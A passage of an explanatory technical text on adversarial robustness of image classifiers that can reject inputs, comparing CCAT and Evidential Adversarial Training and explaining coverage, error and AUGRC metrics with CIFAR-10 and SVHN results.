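CCAT also has lower clean error than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at 10.1% compared with 16.6% before rejection. Rejection lowers these errors to 6.7% and 15.5%.

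The robust error rates for CCAT are less certain than those for ordinary training. On SVHN at 0.03, the most successful single run of an attack found errors on 23.6% of images, and all 84 runs together found them on 39.1%. For ordinary training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Different runs found errors on different images for the CCAT network, so further runs might find still more.

### Coverage and error

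An error of 11.9% for CCAT at 0.4 does not mean that it classifies the other 88.1% of attacked digits correctly. Stutz and colleagues calculate

error = (images with an accepted, wrong perturbation) / (images with any accepted perturbation)

The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so nearly every image counts in the denominator. If the program rejects every harmful perturbation of an image, that image counts as a success, even though the attacker has prevented a correct answer. Ordinary robust accuracy would count it as a failure whenever the rejected answer was wrong.

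An evaluator therefore needs to report both coverage, the share of images that the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. The invented results below are for 1,000 attacked images.

| System | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 450 | 90% | 50% |
| B | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 10% |

B makes far fewer mistakes but gives only 180 correct answers, compared with 450. It is the better choice if a person can check the 800 rejected images, but possibly the worse one if a rejection stops a vehicle. An attacker may also want to cause rejections. Error alone can't rank systems that refuse to answer, because a system that rejects every image makes no errors but is useless.

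The 99% rule limits how many correctly classified clean images a system rejects, but not how many attacked ones. The evaluator should fix the threshold on clean images and use it for every test budget, because the size of an attack isn't known in advance. The evaluator can then plot coverage and error separately against the budget.

The attack used for each curve should target the quantity that curve measures, because the two worst cases may occur under different perturbations. To find the largest number of accepted mistakes, the attacker should maximise confidence in a wrong class. To find the lowest coverage, the attacker should minimise the highest class probability.

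### Evidential Adversarial Training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, propose Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), which represents uncertainty differently. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class, and the class probabilities are

p_k = α_k / S, where α_k = e_k + 1 and S is the sum of all α_k

With ten classes and no evidence, every class has a probability of 10%. With 90 units of evidence for "horse" and none for anything else, α is 91 for horse and 1 for each of the other classes, so horse has a probability of 91%. The system rejects an image if the entropy of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal.

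The training loss has two parts:

L = L_EV(clean image) + β · D(log α_clean, log α_attacked)

The first part rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for wrong ones. The second measures how much an attack changes the network's evidence, and the training attack searches for the largest such change. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no log α_k changes by more than ρ, no class probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). For example, with ρ = 0.1, a probability of 60% cannot fall below about 49%.

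Within the training budget, CCAT trains the network to lower its confidence as the perturbation grows, while EV-AT trains it to keep its output close to the one for the clean image. The EV-AT loss does not directly train the network to lower its confidence beyond that budget.

Sournac and colleagues' main comparison of perturbation strengths uses 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and EV-AT has the highest accuracy at every budget. They interpret this as improved robustness beyond the standard setting of 8/255. But none of the attacks exceeds 8/255, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage continues for larger attacks.

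To measure rejection, they use the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The evaluator sorts the images by the system's certainty, highest first, and lets the system answer a growing share of them, called the coverage. The generalised risk at each coverage is the share of all images that the system has answered wrongly. AUGRC is the average of this risk over all coverages, so lower values are better. If the network misclassifies a share e of the images, AUGRC would be e/2 if the order were random and e²/2 if every correct answer came before every wrong one.

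The table gives results at 8/255 for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained with Cutout, which hides random patches of the training images. TRADES-AWP extends TRADES by also perturbing the network's weights, and IKL-AT uses a modified measure of the difference between predictions on clean and attacked images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
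| Adversarial training | 84.42% | 52.07% | 12.20% | 15.54% |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.40% | 56.39% | 11.17% | 13.41% |
| IKL-AT | 82.67% | 55.85% | 12.14% | 14.06% |
| EV-AT | 87.37% | 56.49% | 10.42% | 13.14% |

EV-AT has the best value in every column, but the reason for its lower AUGRC depends on the method it is compared with. At EV-AT's AutoAttack accuracy, a perfect ranking of inputs by uncertainty would give an AUGRC of 9.47%, and EV-AT is 0.95 points above that. Ordinary adversarial training is 0.71 points above its own optimum, so its AUGRC is higher than EV-AT's only because it makes more mistakes. TRADES-AWP has almost the same accuracy as EV-AT but is 1.66 points above its optimum, so EV-AT's lead over it comes from better uncertainty estimates.

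Judging by the last column, AutoAttack appears to be too mild a test of rejection. It is at least as good as PGD at causing errors, yet AUGRC is higher under PGD for all seven methods in the study. One likely reason is that the standard AutoAttack program returns the original picture when it fails to fool the network. The correct answers then come from clean pictures, on which the network is confident, while many of the wrong ones come from perturbations that only just succeeded, so the two groups are easy to separate.

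EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP shrinks from 0.75 points under AutoAttack to 0.27 under PGD. With AugMix, another form of data augmentation, the lead under PGD is 0.12 points, much less than the variation between training runs. Some of the decrease may come from the scoring. The PGD comparison uses the same entropy score for every method, which raises EV-AT's clean AUGRC from 2.64% to 2.85%.

Even these results suggest that refusal is not a complete defence. Sournac and colleagues find that, with AugMix, TRADES-AWP can accept only 26% of images under AutoAttack while keeping its error at 5%, and IKL-AT only 23%. Unlike the attack by Stutz and colleagues, neither AutoAttack nor ordinary PGD searches for the most confident mistake, so coverage at the same error could be even lower.
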